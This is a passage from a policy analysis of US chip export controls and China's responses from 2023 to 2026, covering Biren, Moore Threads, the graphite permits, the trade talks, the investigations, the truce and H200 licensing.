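These cases support the ministry's claim about unpredictability more than its claim about losses. A company that plans a factory over ten years cannot easily work with permissions that change every year or two. But the October 2023 rules disrupted foreign chipmakers' planning less than the 2022 rules and the 2025 withdrawal did.

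### Biren and Moore Threads

Moore Threads and Biren, the two newly listed companies, protested at once. Moore Threads pointed to its "sound export control compliance management system" in an open letter quoted by Gao, a reporter for the Chinese trade publication JW Insights. Biren also stressed that it obeyed the law wherever it operated. BIS had listed the companies for developing advanced chips, which both do openly, and had not accused them of breaking any law, so neither reply answers the US case. Biren promised to appeal, but its chances were poor because removal from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote.

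The most serious practical effect of the listing was on Biren's and Moore Threads' access to outside foundries. TSMC had already suspended work for Biren in 2022 to comply with US rules, according to The Korea Times' *US sanctions on Biren and Moore Threads strike strong blow*, which cites Bloomberg. The listing made that problem harder to solve.

A Chinese foundry such as SMIC was the obvious alternative, but large chips are hard to make on older equipment. Rhodium Group illustrates this with two chips that TSMC made by a similar process. About 600 of Apple's small A13 phone processors fit on one silicon wafer, so if 20 random defects each ruin one chip, 580 are still good, a yield of 97 per cent. Only 66 of Nvidia's A100 chips fit on the same wafer, so the same 20 defects leave 46 good ones, a yield of 70 per cent. Older machines also have to print each layer in several passes, which adds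 chances for error. Rhodium thought SMIC might eventually be able to make Biren's chip if it accepted high costs and low yields.

Before the US added them to its Entity List, Biren had raised 4.7 billion yuan (about $640 million) within 18 months of its founding, and Moore Threads had reached an estimated valuation of more than 20 billion yuan, The Korea Times reported. Zhang Xiaorong, a Chinese analyst quoted in the report, expected demand to plunge because of the sanctions.

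In 2024, the first full year after the United States added Moore Threads and Biren to its Entity List, Moore Threads' revenue rose from about 124 million yuan to about 438 million, and Biren's rose from about 62 million to about 337 million. Each company still lost about 1.5 billion yuan that year. Moore Threads then raised about 8 billion yuan in an initial public offering in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren raised about HK$5.6 billion in one in Hong Kong the following month.

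On one reading of this record, being placed on the Entity List held the companies back. Biren was reportedly considering a Hong Kong share listing as early as 2023 but did not list until 2026, although the delay may have had other causes. Without access to TSMC, both companies had to sell chips that were harder and more expensive to make, and their losses were several times their revenue.

The controls may instead have protected Chinese chip designers. Chinese technology companies that can't rely on Nvidia have to buy chips from other suppliers, and investors who expect this will buy shares in chip designers that are losing money.

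The timing supports the first reading for 2024 and the second for the period since. The two companies' combined revenue in 2024 was a little over $100 million, less than half a per cent of what Nvidia earned from Chinese customers in almost the same twelve months. Their home market was barely protected from Nvidia while the H20 was on sale. That changed in 2025, when Nvidia's sales began to dry up, and the two companies listed their shares within a year. The money they raised reflects investors' hopes, but it is not evidence that either company can get enough chips made, which the Entity List still obstructs.

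### Whether the security gains justify the costs

The US government can concede much of the ministry's economic argument and still defend the controls. It answers that it accepts some commercial cost in exchange for security, as governments do when they forbid the sale of missiles. Economic theory gives this some support. Crosignani and colleagues cite one model in which a dominant country can gain from such restrictions even though its own companies lose some value, and another in which broad restrictions on semiconductors could leave the country better off overall.

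Nobody has measured the security benefits of the controls, and the same researchers found no systematic evidence on how those benefits compare with the losses. Smuggling makes the comparison less favourable to the controls, because each restricted chip that reaches China reduces the benefit while honest exporters still bear the cost. CSIS estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 such chips were already in China in 2023.

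Critics add that the harm will grow. A Chinese company that loses its American supplier looks for a Chinese one, and may never switch back. The New York Fed study found that listed Chinese companies ended up with about as many suppliers as before, but more of them were Chinese. Software could make the change permanent in AI chips. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst quoted by Tao and Chi, argued that as more developers adapt their programs to domestic hardware, Nvidia will face tougher competition in China even if Washington relaxes the rules. He conceded that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware.

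Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chip industry and would have replaced American suppliers as soon as it could. On that view, continued sales would have brought US companies revenue for only a few more years, while giving China better computers. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly each country's chip industry advances. Rhodium Group called the October 2023 rules a bet that "time and innovation" favour the United States, which would succeed if American chips improve faster than Chinese substitutes catch up. If the bet fails, Nvidia's enormous profits would let it withstand the losses for longer than a smaller US supplier that depends on Chinese customers and cannot replace them with demand from the AI boom.

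## What China did after promising "necessary measures"

The ministry never said what its "necessary measures" would be, so any link between the promise and a later Chinese step needs evidence. The best evidence is a statement by China connecting the step to the October 2023 rules. It also helps if the timing fits and the step applies to the United States. Timing alone proves little, because the two governments have restricted each other's trade so often since 2022 that almost any step comes soon after some grievance.

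| Step | Did China link it to the October 2023 rules? | Time after the promise | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export permits for graphite | No | 2 days | Buyers in every country |
| Protest to the US commerce secretary | Yes | 29 days | United States, at no cost |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports | No | 13 months | United States |
| Investigation into US chip measures | Yes, along with other measures | Nearly 23 months | United States, if penalties follow |

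### Graphite

Graphite is a form of carbon, and virtually all electric-car batteries use it in the anode, the negatively charged part. On 20 October 2023 the ministry and China's customs administration announced that from 1 December exporters would need a permit for two groups of graphite products. Their notice (商务部, 2023) covers:

- synthetic graphite that is more than 99.9 per cent pure, has a flexural strength (resistance to bending) above 30 megapascals and a density above 1.73 grams per cubic centimetre, and products made from it;
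- natural flake graphite and its products, including spherical and expanded graphite.

An exporter applies through its provincial commerce department. It submits the contract, a technical description or test report, proof of the end user and end use, a profile of the buyer, and its managers' identity papers. The ministry then decides, but exports that significantly affect national security also need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. Unlike the US chip rule, the notice applies the same rules to all destinations and contains no presumption of denial.

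China could do a lot of damage by refusing such permits. It produced about 850,000 of the world's 1.3 million tonnes of graphite in 2022, or 65 per cent, according to US Geological Survey figures quoted in Global Times' *China approves graphite exports under optimized control measures* (2023). It also refined more than 90 per cent of the graphite used in battery anodes, as Dawn's *China restricts export of graphite products* (2023) reported.

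Commentators abroad quickly linked the permits to the chip rules. In CSIS's *China's New Graphite Restrictions*, Emily Benson and Thibault Denamiel wrote that China had acted "in response to the widened U.S. controls", but they cited no Chinese official saying so.

The ministry described the measures as a revision of old rules, under which China had kept some graphite products under temporary export controls since 2006. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, which compared the old and new lists, China placed three of the eight old items under formal controls and lifted controls on the other five. Those five, which include carbon electrodes for furnaces, are used mainly in steelmaking and other basic industries. At a press conference transcribed in MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Holds Regular Press Conference (November 30, 2023)* (2023), spokesperson Shu Jueting said that the government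 had consulted companies beforehand and that the measures "do not target any country or region".

The procedure supports the ministry's account. Officials can hardly consult an industry and get the cabinet's approval in three days, so they must have drafted most of the notice before they saw the US rules. But Shu acknowledged "tightening control on some other products", and the new category of natural flake graphite looks broader than the two items it replaced, expanded graphite and surface-treated spherical graphite. Officials may also have had the draft ready and chosen when to release it, since the press had already reported that new US rules might be coming.

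Graphite would be an odd choice for retaliation over chips, though, because it matters far more to carmakers than to chipmakers. The European Union was then weighing tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and that would explain the choice at least as well. The United States also relied less on Chinese supplies than its allies did. According to CSIS, China supplied 33 per cent of US graphite imports, against 90 per cent of Japan's graphite and about 93 per cent of South Korea's anode materials.

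Export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, would have matched the US rules more closely. China produces 90 per cent of the world's gallium and 60 per cent of its germanium. But it had required export permits for both since 1 August 2023, eleven weeks before the US rules. Benson and Denamiel connected that requirement with Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment.

The day before the graphite permit requirement took effect, the ministry had received no applications. Two weeks later MOFCOM (2023) announced that it had approved several, but didn't give their number or destinations. Benson and Denamiel had suggested that if China went on approving most exports, the permits would be more a signal than a reprisal. The early approvals fit that reading, but they don't show how many applications the ministry refused or left pending.

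### Talks with Washington

China's best-documented response to the October 2023 rules was to complain about them in person. That August, the two countries had agreed to an information exchange to "reduce misunderstanding of U.S. national security policies", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce*. By that description, Washington would use the exchange to explain its controls, not to negotiate them. Officials planned the first meeting for 29 August, seven weeks before the new rules.

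Commerce minister Wang Wentao met Raimondo again in San Francisco on 16 November. He "expressed concern about the final rules" on chips, according to a ministry statement quoted in *China raises concerns with US over export controls, sanctions, tariffs* (Cash, 2023). He also told her that the two sides should discuss "the boundary between national security concerns and trade and economic cooperation".

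This position was more moderate than the ministry's demand a month earlier that Washington remove the controls without delay, because proposing to discuss a boundary means accepting that some controls may be legitimate. Wang repeated the charge of overstretching, CGTN reported, but the ministry still called the talks "pragmatic, constructive and fruitful".

By January 2024, other disputes had taken priority over the October rules. In a call with Raimondo, Wang expressed "grave concerns" that Washington was pressing ASML to stop some shipments of lithography machines weeks before a Dutch ban was due to take effect, according to the trade publication AJOT. He also raised a US survey of how much American companies depend on Chinese-made chips.

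Washington responded in a call later that year. In its published summary of the call, quoted in Delaney's *US tells China hi-tech trade limits are 'not negotiable'*, it stated that "US national security is not negotiable". The headline applies "not negotiable" to the trade limits rather than to security, but this made little difference in practice, since Raimondo defended the limits and the summary contained no offer to change them.

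### The export ban of December 2024

China's next big step targeted the United States. The ministry issued a notice on 3 December 2024 (Global Times, *MOFCOM suspends part of export control measures to US*, 2025), the day after Washington published another large package of chip controls.

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes the notice's two clauses. One bans exports of dual-use items to US military users or for military purposes. The other generally bans exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. It also requires stricter checks on who will use Chinese graphite there and for what.

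Given its timing, the ban was a reply to the December 2024 package, not a delayed answer to the October 2023 rules. The two are still indirectly connected, because the permit system China imposed on gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023 let it single out American buyers of all three so quickly. In hindsight, the graphite notice looks more useful to Beijing than it did at the time, but that isn't evidence that officials planned the later ban when they wrote it.

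### The investigation of September 2025

On 13 September 2025 the ministry opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into US measures against China's chip sector. Its announcement, *就美国对华集成电路领域相关措施发起反歧视立案调查* (2025), does name the October 2023 rules, alongside the export controls of October 2022, December 2024 and January 2025. The investigation also covers US tariffs since 2018, the limits that the US chipmaking subsidy law places on business in China, and American guidance from May 2025 against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

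China's Foreign Trade Law allows the government to take "corresponding measures" against a country that discriminates against China in trade. The Ministry of Commerce can gather evidence through questionnaires, hearings and site visits before it rules. It set a three-month term for the investigation, which it could extend, and gave Washington 30 days to ask for consultations. The ministry also again promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies.

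Such an investigation can lead to penalties. *商务部双轨反制出击，对美芯片产业启动反倾销与反歧视调查*, by 蒋, 熊 and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the one earlier case, which concerned Canadian tariffs on Chinese electric cars, steel and aluminium. The ministry opened it in September 2024 and ruled against Canada in March 2025. Within two weeks China imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on Canadian rapeseed oil, oil cake and peas, and 25 per cent on seafood and pork. The lawyers thought findings in the American case could support a future Chinese list of countermeasures on chips.

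The date suggests a more immediate purpose, which was to give Beijing something to trade away in negotiations. The ministry opened the investigation just before planned trade talks, as Bloomberg's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025) pointed out, and those talks began in Madrid the next day. On the day it opened the investigation, the ministry also began a second one that it could trade away, an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips of the kind that Texas Instruments sells. Chinese imports of such chips had risen 324.9 per cent in a year to a record in July, though from a small base, according to S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025).

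The anti-discrimination investigation was due to end in December 2025 unless extended. China does not appear to have issued a ruling or penalty like those in the Canadian case. Its clearest formal reply to the October 2023 rules has therefore done the United States no harm so far, beyond any leverage it gave Beijing in the talks.

### The truce

In the autumn of 2025 each government suspended export restrictions it had announced weeks earlier. Washington suspended for a year its "affiliates rule" of 29 September, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, according to MOFCOM. In return, China suspended its 9 October export controls. Most of these concerned rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, but CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) also lists lithium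 batteries and synthetic graphite for anodes.

China also suspended until 27 November 2026 the clause of the December 2024 notice that banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports. The ban on supplies to US military users stayed in force. According to a US fact sheet quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, China was to issue general licences for these metals, rare earths and graphite to American users and their suppliers. General licences make the permit system easier to comply with but don't remove it, so the 2023 graphite controls remained in place after the truce.

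The US chip rules of October 2023 also stayed in force. China used its hold on rare earth supplies to win a delay of the affiliates rule, a newer US measure that would have affected many more companies.

When the suspensions were due to expire in November 2026, China renewed them for two months instead of another year. On 9 November it extended the suspension of its rare earth controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The same day, it extended the suspension of its April 2025 ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations. On 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

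Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the new term roughly matched the trade truce's. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also means that Beijing can let the ban return within weeks if the talks go badly.

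On 16 November, shortly before the last of these extensions, Washington published new restrictions on Chinese companies' access to AI chips abroad. The next day the ministry repeated its usual accusations of abuse and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). "Countermeasures" is stronger than "necessary measures", but the threat was conditional. A week later the ministry prolonged a concession to the United States. Beijing evidently does not follow every warning about chips with a penalty, even when one is available.

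### What remains of the US controls

Three years after the ministry demanded that the US end its chip controls, their core remains in place, and they are wider in some respects. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS still controls chips under the category it rewrote in October 2023 and still applies the foreign direct product rule to them worldwide. The November 2026 rule restores earlier licence requirements for a wider group of countries, after a period when it was unclear which requirements still applied.

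BIS did not restrict rented computing power in 2023, but it now requires a licence for controlled chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a datacentre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. This is equivalent to about 2,400 A800s, at 4,992 TPP each. Datacentres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

Washington has meanwhile eased its controls on some Nvidia chips. In July 2025, three months after it began requiring licences for the H20, it said it would grant them. CISTEC's *米中協議の概要* (2025), a briefing from a Japanese trade-control centre, summarises press reports that Nvidia had to pay the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds as a condition. Nvidia told investors that no published rule required this payment and that the arrangement could lead to lawsuits.

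The H200 was a much larger concession. Nvidia's published speeds give it a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the October 2023 rule's threshold for presumed denial and nearly seven times the H20's TPP. In January 2026 Washington began to consider H200 applications case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On their way from Taiwan, the chips had to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25 per cent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

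This time Beijing held up the trade. After Washington cleared the H20, China's internet regulator said the chip had serious security problems, and the authorities told companies to avoid it, according to CISTEC. China required import licences for the H200 and granted few. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first significant deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

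AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be about 100,000, a sixth of the stock in Hong Kong. Nvidia gave no reason when it halted its shipments.

China's import limits weaken the ministry's complaint that US controls obstruct normal business. The obstacle to H200 sales in 2026 came largely from China, and Chinese authorities had themselves cited security to discourage companies from buying the H20, an ordinary commercial purchase. Beijing can still consistently object to a foreign embargo while preferring that Chinese companies buy at home. It wants to depend less on American technology, and the US government may cut off sales at any time.

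None of this easing helped Biren and Moore Threads, and there is no public sign that Washington has taken either off the Entity List. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without US approval is a restricted datacentre chip. BIS has now reduced the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.
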